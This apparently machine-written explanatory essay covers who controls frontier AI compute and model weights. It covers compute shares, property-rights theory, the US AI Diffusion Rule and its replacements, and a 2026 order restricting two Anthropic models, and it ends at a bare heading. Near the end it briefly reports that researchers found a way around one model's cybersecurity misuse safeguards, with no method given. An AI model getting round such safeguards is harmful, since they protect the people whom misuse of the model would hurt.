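# Who may govern shared AI infrastructure, frontier compute and model weights

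## What is being shared, and what rights over it a state or company can hold

The international governance of AI infrastructure is the set of rules and agreements that determine who may use the chips and trained models behind the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Few states and companies hold these resources. American companies own most of the chips, Chinese companies own a much smaller share, and nearly every other country depends on terms that the holders and their governments set. Proposals for changing those terms range from export bans and alliances of democracies to jointly owned laboratories and a larger role for the United Nations, and they differ widely in what they would share. A government that offers to "share" AI may mean an account on a website, a building full of chips or a vote on the rules, and a country can receive an account without gaining a vote.

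### Compute, weights and hosted access

*Compute* is computing power, and *frontier compute* comes from clusters of advanced chips large enough to train the most capable models or serve them to many users at once. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit. *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, uses the *H100-equivalent*. To calculate it, Epoch divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

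Training a model on such a cluster produces its *weights*, a file of the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who has a copy, and enough compute to run it, can use the model without asking its maker. Most users have no copy and rely on *hosted access*, which means they send requests to a model running on machines that its owner controls. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes services that offer a ready-made model from firms that rent out hardware for whatever the customer wants to run. A university that rents hardware can train its own model or run weights it has obtained elsewhere, neither of which it can do with hosted access alone.

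Chips are physical objects, so a government can withhold them by requiring export licences. Since 2022 the United States has limited which AI chips sellers may ship to China and some other states it regards as a risk (Tavenner, *Should We Track AI Chips?*, 2026). Such limits are easier to enforce because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. But chips can be smuggled, and by one estimate that Tavenner cites, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Smuggling has led to interest in tracking chips, and *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, assesses methods that would let a regulator determine where a chip is. Knowing a chip's location still doesn't establish who is using it, since customers can rent compute remotely. As Epoch AI noted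 in April 2026, US rules generally allowed Chinese customers to rent compute outside China, subject to restrictions on end use and checks against sanctions lists.

To withhold model weights, an owner has to keep them secret, because a copy costs almost nothing to make and leaves the original where it was. Heim and colleagues count preventing the theft of weights among the jobs of a compute provider. Once an owner has published the weights for anyone to download (*open weights*), nobody can recall the copies.

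Control over accounts is enough to govern access to a hosted service. The provider can grant access easily, and it can also check who a customer is, refuse an application or close an account overnight. Heim and colleagues propose that governments use this power by having compute providers restrict customers who break AI rules.

### How much compute the United States, China and everyone else have

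The answer depends on whether one counts by place, by owner or by user.

The latest figures on where AI compute is located come from customs records and data on domestic production. In an estimate of 27 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. The method works because almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the estimate. The report also says the United States took 78% of the compute acquired in the first half of 2026, so the American lead was still growing. China's share by number of chips is about 18%, but its chips are slower on average, partly because export controls keep the fastest ones out.

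An older Epoch AI estimate used a different method, cataloguing individual clusters, and found a similar share for the United States. About three-quarters of the catalogued performance was there in May 2025, with 15% in China. The catalogue covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, and the Federal Reserve (2026), which used the same data, treated the Chinese entries as a lower bound. The American figure therefore looks fairly reliable, unlike the Chinese one. Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in the country.

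Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had roughly a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. These firms often build abroad, so some of the 18% of compute outside the United States and China belongs to American companies and is not in any useful sense the host country's own.

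Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 two of the leading model developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, used about 1.7 million and 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and that both rented nearly all of them from cloud companies. Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million, on its parent company's machines. The AI Index puts the world total at 17.1 million. So one company often holds a model's weights while another holds the machines it runs on, and either can stop the service.

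Little compute remains for others, including Europe. The European Union has about 7% as much AI chip compute as the United States, or 5% as much per person, according to EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute's *AI Competitiveness Tracker* (2026), which uses data from late November. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a country that buys the same amount of compute every year sees its share of new compute fall by 60% annually.

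### Five rights over a resource

Researchers studying fisheries and irrigation met the same confusion over sharing long before AI. People used "common property" for things that a government owned, things that nobody owned and things that a group of users owned and defended. To clear this up, *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources* (Schlager and Ostrom, 1992) divided property into five rights. The paper is about fisheries, but the same rights apply to shared AI resources.

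| Right | In a fishery | Over compute | Over weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Enter the fishing ground | Log in to the cluster | Reach the model through an account, or hold a copy |
| Withdrawal | Take fish | Use chip-hours | Obtain the model's outputs |
| Management | Decide how, when and where users fish; improve the ground | Set quotas, priorities and forbidden uses; expand the cluster | Set forbidden uses and safeguards; retrain the model |
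| Exclusion | Decide who may enter | Decide which customers or nationalities may log in | Decide who gets an account or a copy |
| Alienation | Sell or lease the rights of management and exclusion | Sell or lease the cluster together with control of it | Sell or license control of the model |

Access and withdrawal are rights to use something under existing rules. The other three are rights over the rules themselves. Schlager and Ostrom call this distinction crucial, because whoever makes the rules decides what users will be allowed to do later. The same distinction applies in AI policy, where a *right of access* is permission to use a resource on terms that someone else sets, and a *right of governance* is a say in those terms and in who else gets access.

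Holders tend to accumulate rights in the order the table lists them. Someone with only access and withdrawal rights is an *authorized user*, like the Alaskan salmon fishers who may sell their permits but do not decide how many permits there are. A *claimant* also has management rights. The net fishers of Jambudwip, an island in the Bay of Bengal, decide among themselves where each crew may set its net but cannot turn newcomers away. A state that could vote on a shared cluster's quotas but not on its admissions would likewise be a claimant. A *proprietor* can turn newcomers away, and an *owner* can also sell. Schlager and Ostrom found that proprietors often have strong reasons to invest for the long term even though they cannot sell. This is encouraging for any treaty under which states pay for an installation that none of them may sell.

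The scheme also includes *squatters*, who have no rights. They use a resource at their own risk and cannot enforce a claim when a rights-holder challenges them. The exporting state would see a firm that runs smuggled chips or stolen weights as a squatter, although the firm's own government may protect it effectively.

The rights are harder to separate for weights than for compute. A cloud company can let a customer use a chip for a year and still control the chip. A developer that gives a customer a copy of its weights has, in practice, also handed over management of the model, since the customer can retrain it and remove its safeguards. The only barriers are contracts and laws, which work only where a court will enforce them.

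### A data centre in a third country

Suppose a US cloud company builds a data centre in a country that makes no advanced chips and has no frontier developer. The United States licenses the chip exports on condition that the company screens its customers. The host state provides land, permits and a grid connection. A local university rents part of the cluster. This case is hypothetical but plausible. Epoch AI's catalogue lists a planned campus in Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati company G42 is to build the campus and operate it with several US companies.

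The university is an authorized user. It can log in and use the hours it has paid for, including on its own model. It has no say in prices or priorities, and it cannot bring in a partner that fails the company's screening.

The company comes closest to being an owner. It runs the machines, allocates computing time, chooses the customers and could sell the site. But it doesn't fully control whom it excludes, because the licence requires it to turn some customers away. If the licence also covers resale, the company needs American consent before it can sell the chips.

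The exporting state shares the right to decide who may use the chips (exclusion) and may also be able to veto their sale or transfer (alienation). It doesn't use any of the chip-hours or set quotas. It has less control over chips that have already arrived than over the next shipment, but the company is American and will want that shipment, so the conditions are likely to hold.

The host state can tax the site, regulate its use of power and data, or shut it down. These powers give it some management rights and a blunt right of exclusion. It has no right of access unless it bargained for one. It also cannot grant a customer access on its own authority. If the licence bars the university's foreign researchers, they cannot use the site even with a ministry's approval.

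Approval requires the agreement of all three parties. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish activities linked to firms with headquarters in a country from activities on its territory. Swiss companies account for nine positions in the AI supply chain, while Switzerland's territory hosts one. Vietnamese companies account for one, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov argue that neither link establishes government control by itself. In the example, the host has only the territory, whereas the United States has the headquarters and the licence. A host that wanted more would have to write it into the permit before construction, for instance as a reserved block of chip-hours, a seat where the company sets priorities, or a right to notice and arbitration before anyone cuts off a local customer.

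If the university rents a hosted model on this site instead of bare hardware, it also depends on the model's developer, who can withdraw the model while the chips keep running.

### Which kind of good

Economists sort goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether a provider can keep people out at reasonable cost. Bread is a *private good* because the eater uses it up and the baker can refuse to sell it. Subscription television is a *club good* because one viewer takes nothing from another, but the broadcaster can shut out people who don't pay. A lighthouse is a *public good* because nobody can keep a passing ship from seeing the light, and one ship's use takes nothing from the next. A fishing ground is a *common-pool resource* because every catch leaves fewer fish and keeping boats out is expensive.

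A chip-hour is a private good, because two jobs cannot use the same hour and the operator can exclude anyone. This remains true when several states pay for a cluster and share decisions about it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) nevertheless argues for treating compute and weights as commons, because it defines a commons by its users making decisions collectively. That is a reasonable use of the word, as long as it isn't taken to mean that the rest of the research on fisheries also applies. Much of that research explains how people avoid exhausting a resource when they cannot easily keep others out. Operators of frontier compute can exclude others fairly well, and many countries lack access because of price and policy, not overuse.

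The design principles that Elinor Ostrom drew from long-lived commons do carry over to AI. One is that most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. This principle concerns people already in the group, though advocates of wider participation often cite it. Ostrom's first principle is that the group has clear boundaries, so her principles support giving members a voice but don't imply that outsiders should become members.

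Secret weights are a club good, because another user does not wear them out and the owner can refuse an account. Published weights are close to a public good. But Garrido-Merchán, drawing on later work on knowledge as a commons, notes that while copying a file takes nothing from anyone, hosting and maintaining it uses up scarce labour and machines. Running the model also uses chip-hours, so a country with free weights and few chips can do only as much as its chips allow.

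Refusing someone a copy of model weights is harder to defend than refusing them a chip-hour. A provider can refuse a chip-hour because another user needs it, but copying the weights doesn't leave less for anyone else. The owner therefore has to appeal to its wish to recover the cost of training or to the danger of misuse.

### Four grounds for a say

People who claim a right to govern these resources appeal to different principles, and a country without frontier compute fares very differently under each.

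The most familiar basis for a claim is *ownership or contribution*, meaning that those who paid for a thing decide about it. This gives nothing to a country that did not pay, though the country can reply that it contributed in other ways. Garrido-Merchán observes that developers train frontier models on the writing and images of much of humanity. Liu and Turobov divide the supply chain into 14 layers with 137 elements, many of which are far from the data centre and often overlooked in national strategies. A supplier of materials or packaging can bargain by threatening to withhold them. A claim based on training data is harder to press, because the data have already gone into the models and the contributor can no longer withhold them. States have occasionally set contribution aside by declaring a resource the *common heritage of mankind*, which belongs to humanity as a whole.

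The *all-affected principle* gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. The philosopher Robert Goodin defended it in 2007 as an answer to the old puzzle that a people cannot vote on its own membership, because somebody must first decide who votes. Goodin recognised that whom a decision affects depends on which option wins, so the principle has to include everyone whom any option might affect, which means nearly everybody has a say on nearly everything. Of the available grounds, this one gives a country without compute the broadest basis for a say. If a frontier model can disrupt the country's labour market or help someone attack its banks, the country has a claim to be heard on how the developer releases that model. The principle's practical weakness is that it does not specify how much weight a slightly affected country should have against a gravely affected one.

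Under a narrower test, the *all-subjected principle*, everyone bound by a rule should have a say in it. Export controls clearly bind foreigners when a buyer abroad must accept American conditions on whom it serves. The data centre's host could therefore object that its companies must obey a rule it had no part in making. Whether the principle also covers someone who is merely refused is disputed. One view is that a refusal doesn't order the person to do anything and leaves them as free as before. The other is that a rule forbidding every supplier to deal with a person controls what that person can do about as firmly as a direct order. A country without compute gains a say over export rules if the second view is right, but little otherwise. Either way, the principle gives it no say over the models themselves.

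*Competence* gives control to whoever can keep the resource safe. The security risks are real, since thieves can copy weights and enemies can attack buildings. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. Competence is a different test from regime type, because a democracy can have poor security and an autocracy good security, although *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) addresses its plans for AI infrastructure to democracies in particular. Competence is a much better argument for custody, meaning who guards the machines and the weights, than for a monopoly on rules, since a state can help decide what a model may do without storing a copy of it. A country with no frontier compute will usually fail the test today. It could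 pass later by meeting a published security standard, if the present holders agree to write one and let others inspect.

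## The United States AI Diffusion Rule and what replaced it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the US Commerce Department, issued what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule set a detailed security standard for anyone holding large numbers of advanced chips abroad. Companies could qualify by meeting the standard, but countries could not, because the government had already assigned each country to a group by other means.

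Earlier American controls on AI chips had concentrated on China and some other states. BIS's 2025 rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, extended them worldwide. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips, or the weights of the most capable closed models, to any user in any country, and set out exemptions and policies for deciding applications. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a think tank analysis, suggested that the rule might be "the most ambitious exercise of technological statecraft in modern history". Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before that deadline the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS repealed most of it in November 2026.

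### Partners, capped countries and embargoed countries

The partners were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based in these 18 places could buy any number of chips for use there. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the copy of the regulation in AGORA's public archive, required each buyer to certify first that it would not pass the chips to companies based elsewhere, or rent them to such companies for training controlled models, without BIS's permission.

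The embargoed countries were those under a US arms embargo, plus Macau. BIS would normally refuse applications for these countries and for companies based in them, wherever those companies operated. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Germany therefore counted as Chinese. The law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, lists China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Haiti, Somalia and the Central African Republic in this group. BIS took the group from its existing country lists, so it includes states such as Haiti that are not usually seen as rivals in AI.

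Nearly everyone else lived in a capped country, where BIS would normally approve licences until the country reached a fixed total, then refuse them.

| | 18 partners | Capped countries | Embargoed countries and Macau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | No limit for local companies | Licences up to a national cap; small orders exempt | Normally refused |
| Controlled closed weights | No licence for local companies | Normally refused to local companies | Normally refused |
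| Trusted status for data centre operators | Available for sites in many countries | Available one country at a time | Unavailable |

### What the caps came to in chips

BIS set the caps in units of *total processing performance* (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. Dividing by this figure converts the rule's limits into H100-equivalents:

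- National cap: 790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100-equivalents
- Small-order exemption: 26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1,700 H100-equivalents

These results agree with the figures of 50,000 and 1,700 "advanced GPUs" (the usual type of AI chip) in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Because the limits were set in units of performance, a country that bought faster chips could buy fewer of them. For example, the cap would have covered about 21,400 of Google's TPUv7 chips.

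The national cap was a total for 2025 to 2027 and excluded chips delivered before 2025. It allowed an entire country to license about 3% of the computing power that OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025, which was about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. A country could double its cap by giving the US government assurances on export controls, clean energy and technology security.

The small-order exemption applied to each recipient every year, and exempt orders did not count towards the national cap. BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) defines the recipient as the ultimate parent company, so a firm could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. The White House expected the exemption to cover the overwhelming majority of orders, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations. That may well have been true by number of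 orders, but it would not have been true by amount of compute, because the biggest buyers order far more than 1,700 chips at a time.

### Trusted data centre operators

A capped country could have hosted much more compute than its cap if operators approved by BIS had owned it. The rule let BIS approve data centre operators in advance, who could then import chips without a licence for each shipment. Chips for approved operators did not count against the host country's cap, according to BIS's guidance for exporters, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

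Companies based in the United States or a partner country could apply for *universal* status. A universal operator could place up to 7% of its total AI compute in any one country outside the partner group, and up to 25% across all such countries. American operators also had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States. Google had roughly a quarter of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. For a company with that much compute, 7% would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents, six times a national cap.

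Companies based in capped countries could apply only for *national* status, which covered one country at a time and depended on an arrangement between that country's government and the US government. Each company's allowance per country rose every quarter until it reached 5,064,000,000 TPP in 2027, or about 320,000 H100-equivalents. A capped country with a strong domestic cloud company could in principle have built a large AI industry this way. But either government could end the arrangement, and BIS could then revoke the company's status.

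The conditions required operators to meet the US government's own standard for sensitive cloud systems, with an outside assessor certifying compliance every year. Operators also had to vet staff, keep windows out of server areas, report their chips twice a year and remove advanced Chinese chips from their supply chains. National operators had to give BIS a list of their customers. Operators were also responsible for ensuring that nobody used the chips for human rights abuses or the repression of democracy. This was the closest the rule came to a democratic test, and it applied to how the chips were used rather than to how the host country chose its government.

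In Schlager and Ostrom's scheme, people in a capped country could have gained extensive rights of access and withdrawal. The United States largely kept the right to exclude, because it decided which operators to approve and could reverse those decisions.

### The control on closed weights

The rule also created the first American export control on model weights. According to Perkins Coie, it covered closed models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers who published their weights needed no licence. BIS also exempted closed models trained with less computation than it would take to match the capabilities of the best published model. This second exemption grew automatically as open models improved, unlike the exceptions to the chip controls listed in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

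The control applied to weights that anyone, anywhere, produced on controlled American chips. A developer in Paris that trained a frontier model on Nvidia chips would have needed a US licence to give a copy to a customer in Brazil, and BIS would normally have refused. The same developer could have published the weights without a licence. Exempting published weights makes some sense as a security policy if BIS believed that developers would seldom publish their best models. The control is a clear case for the all-subjected principle, since a French company would have had to obey an American rule about its own product.

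BIS left hosted access alone. Trusted operators could let customers in capped countries use a controlled model through an account, as long as the weights stayed in a secure facility. (In June 2026 the government went further and barred foreigners from two Anthropic models.)

### Why these 18?

The White House said that the partners combined robust systems for protecting technology with technology sectors "aligned with the national security and foreign policy interests of the United States". BIS described them as places where chips were comparatively unlikely to be diverted, meaning resold or secretly moved to a forbidden user. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) described the group more narrowly, as the allies that had sided with Washington on China, particularly on export controls. The regulatory text lists the partners by name and contains no criteria that an excluded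 country could try to meet.

All 18 partners are democracies, but BIS left most democracies off the list, including India, Brazil, Switzerland, Austria, Portugal, Poland, Chile, Uruguay and Costa Rica, which all faced caps. BIS was not sorting countries by regime type, since that would have given it no reason to put Portugal below Spain.

Alliances with the United States don't explain the list much better. Of NATO's 32 members, 19 were outside the group: Albania, Bulgaria, Croatia, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia and Türkiye. The Philippines and Thailand, American treaty allies in Asia, were also outside it. Ireland, which is militarily neutral, and Taiwan, with which the United States has had no defence treaty since 1980, were both partners.

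The list also divided the European Union, with ten members inside and 17 outside. Fourteen of the 17 belong to NATO, and the others are Austria, Cyprus and Malta. EU countries apply a common regulation to exports of sensitive goods, and goods move freely between them. National authorities enforce the regulation, so the quality of controls could still differ, but BIS published no comparison to show countries such as Portugal or Poland where their controls had fallen short.

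The Diplomat's explanation fits best. Several partners, including the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, are indispensable to making advanced chips, and the United States needs them to enforce its controls on China. A country with nothing similar to offer was less likely to be a partner, however well it governed itself.

### The security case and the objections to it

BIS argued that sending advanced chips or weights to any foreign country increases the risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is trustworthy and the country is an ally with good controls. It cited American intelligence assessments that AI could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. It also pointed to reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries the controls did not cover. If the United States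 closed only the routes already in use, buyers could move to others.

Later evidence supports BIS on the scale of smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 13 times the national cap. A cap limits the loss from any one country even if local enforcement fails completely. Auditing operators wouldn't do this, because a host government could still seize a data center with a good security certificate.

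The government also had a commercial and strategic aim. The White House wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails", and BIS gave American technological leadership as a reason for letting US companies build large clusters abroad. That aim helps explain why an American company could put 300,000 H100-equivalents in a country whose own firms, if unapproved, had to share a total of 49,900.

Industry and several US partners and allies protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The obvious objection for a chip maker was that a customer who reached the cap might switch to a Chinese supplier and stay there. The government could reply that small orders were exempt and that large buyers could become trusted operators. This answer is fair for the big American cloud companies but weaker for a medium-sized foreign company that needs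 5,000 chips and cannot afford American-grade certification. Such companies are also the most likely to switch. It is hard to say how many would have done so, because Chinese chips were slower on average and the caps never took effect.

Excluded states could object that the rule treated them as a risk without showing that they were one. BIS answered that risk exists everywhere and that it had to account for how the risk varies. This reasoning justifies requiring licences worldwide but not an unexplained list, particularly when BIS had already written a security standard that it could have used to let more countries in.

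The rule would also have left importing countries dependent on decisions made in Washington. Licences for these chips would generally have lasted one year instead of the usual four, and BIS had set no caps beyond 2027. BIS told exporters that it could not set later caps because security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry were all changing. This is true, but a government deciding whether to build its health service or universities around American chips would have wanted to know more. It could submit comments, offer assurances in exchange for a higher cap, or negotiate directly with Washington, but it had no neutral body to appeal to.

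### A rule that was neither enforced nor repealed

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that BIS promised a formal notice and a replacement, and told its officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime. BIS issued the formal notice eighteen months later.

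Companies in most capped countries, including Portugal, Poland and Brazil, could immediately buy advanced chips without a licence, because BIS went back to requiring licences for a shorter list of destinations. Companies based in China or another embargoed country still needed a licence wherever they operated. That requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, but exporters were uncertain enough about it that BIS had to confirm it at the end of May 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains.

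Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether a press release could suspend a regulation. The office decided on 12 May 2026 that the instruction not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in force. It advised exporters to consider their exposure, because the statute of limitations for export violations is five years. Foreign buyers therefore depended on an informal promise that a later administration could have withdrawn.

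### Bilateral deals and the price of chips

The administration negotiated with individual governments, starting in the Gulf, rather than issue a general rule. It agreed a framework for AI cooperation with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in May 2025 and reached an agreement with Saudi Arabia. Both had been capped countries under the Diffusion Rule, and both are monarchies with the money and energy for large data centres.

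The UAE's arrangement became law in July 2026. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) describes a rule that moved the UAE into the group of countries that receives the most favourable treatment under American export law, although the UAE belongs to none of the four multilateral export control regimes. BIS's reasons for the change were the UAE's defence partnership with the United States, its AI agreement, its help in a military operation and its own system of trade controls.

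The new status is narrower than it sounds. Only named recipients can receive advanced chips without a licence:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces
- two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42
- eight American AI companies and their UAE subsidiaries

The approvals for G42 and Core42 lapse after 270 days, in early April 2027, unless the two companies become "US companies", a term the rule does not define. An Emirati business that is not on the list gains nothing. The United States can revise the arrangement quickly because it rests on administrative decisions about particular companies. The July rule gave Saudi Arabia no comparable status.

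In early 2026 the Commerce Department considered turning this approach into a general system. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, officials wanted foreign buyers of large numbers of chips to invest in American AI infrastructure. Orders of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips would go through an expedited process, and medium-sized buyers would need the department's authorisation before applying for a licence. The department cited its Middle East agreements as the model.

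By then, a final rule had gone to the White House office that reviews regulations. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) dates the submission to 26 February and identifies the rule as a continuation of the Diffusion rulemaking. The department apparently meant to use the rule to carry out the investment plan. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the department withdrew it on 13 March.

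Instead of testing whether a country was aligned with the United States, the draft would have set something closer to a price for chips. Foreign buyers would have received them in return for paying for infrastructure in the United States. Contributing to a shared resource is a reasonable basis for a claim to it, but these buyers would have had no say in how the infrastructure or the chips were run. Rich autocracies could have afforded the terms more easily than poor democracies.

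### Chips for China

On 13 January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse to license certain chips for China and Macau, and replaced it with case-by-case review. Of all the policy changes, this one is the hardest to reconcile with the original security case. It covers Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, and comparable or weaker chips. BIS set the limits at a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000, about a third more than the H100's, and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second.

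Exporters must meet several conditions, including having an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips before shipment, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The new policy covers only direct exports from the United States. BIS still presumes it will refuse a Chinese company's application for chips for its data centre in a third country, so the same company could obtain H200s for Shanghai but be refused them for Singapore. A direct sale is easier to monitor, but that hardly explains the difference if the aim is to keep compute from Chinese companies.

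President Trump defended the policy as good for American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, as saying that controls should "evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security". This defence is reasonable up to a point, since the H200 was no longer among the fastest chips. But BIS had proposed in 2025 to cap Poland's purchases, largely because some of the chips might end up in China. It is harder to argue against controlled sales to Poland if controlled sales to China itself are acceptable.

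### The rule of November 2026

A formal replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. It removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, and tightened other controls on China.

Since 2009 BIS had held that renting out computing power was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that Chinese companies could therefore rent chips abroad that they could not buy. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The threshold equals only about 760 H100-equivalents, and BIS adds together data centres that operate as a linked system. Operators already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.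 BIS (2026) said the change brings remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. This criterion again has little to do with regime type or alliance. Brazil and Indonesia hold competitive elections, and Thailand is a US treaty ally. The armed forces of the UAE, however, can receive the same chips without a licence.

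American companies operating in the five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. A Brazilian cloud company therefore needs a licence to buy chips that an American competitor in São Paulo can import without one. It can apply for the licence or rent from the competitor. It can also send BIS comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

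## The June 2026 order barring foreigners from two Anthropic models

The Diffusion Rule would have stopped most companies in capped countries from obtaining a frontier model's weights, but it left them free to use the model through an account. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls to account access for the first time. It ordered Anthropic, a leading American developer, to keep foreigners everywhere from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, including Americans. The department withdrew the order 18 days later.

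### Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted access to some of its models before the government did. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. It gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their own software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists the launch partners as the Linux Foundation and ten large American companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase.

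About 50 organisations had access at first. On 2 June Anthropic announced it was adding about 150 more, in more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet the company's security requirements, and each maintained software on which a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

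The *Financial Times* named 14 of the countries, and Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces the list. Twelve of them, including France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, had been partners under the Diffusion Rule. The other two, India and Switzerland, had faced caps.

An outsider could learn more from Anthropic's conditions than from the Diffusion Rule's bare list of countries. But meeting the conditions did not entitle anyone to a place, because Anthropic still chose the partners. In Schlager and Ostrom's terms, the partners were authorized users and Anthropic held the right of exclusion. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that the European Union wanted access to Mythos to study its implications. The EU was still asking in July. OpenAI had a similar list of permitted users, called Daybreak.

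### The order of 12 June

On the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. It invited developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before giving them to other partners, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). Participation was voluntary, and under its own terms the order could not be read to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

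Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious this was.

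The Commerce Department's letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or releasing it to a foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The Diffusion Rule had given companies four months to comply, but Anthropic had about 90 minutes, according to a customer's legal complaint described in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

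Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to the recall of a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

### Why the government acted

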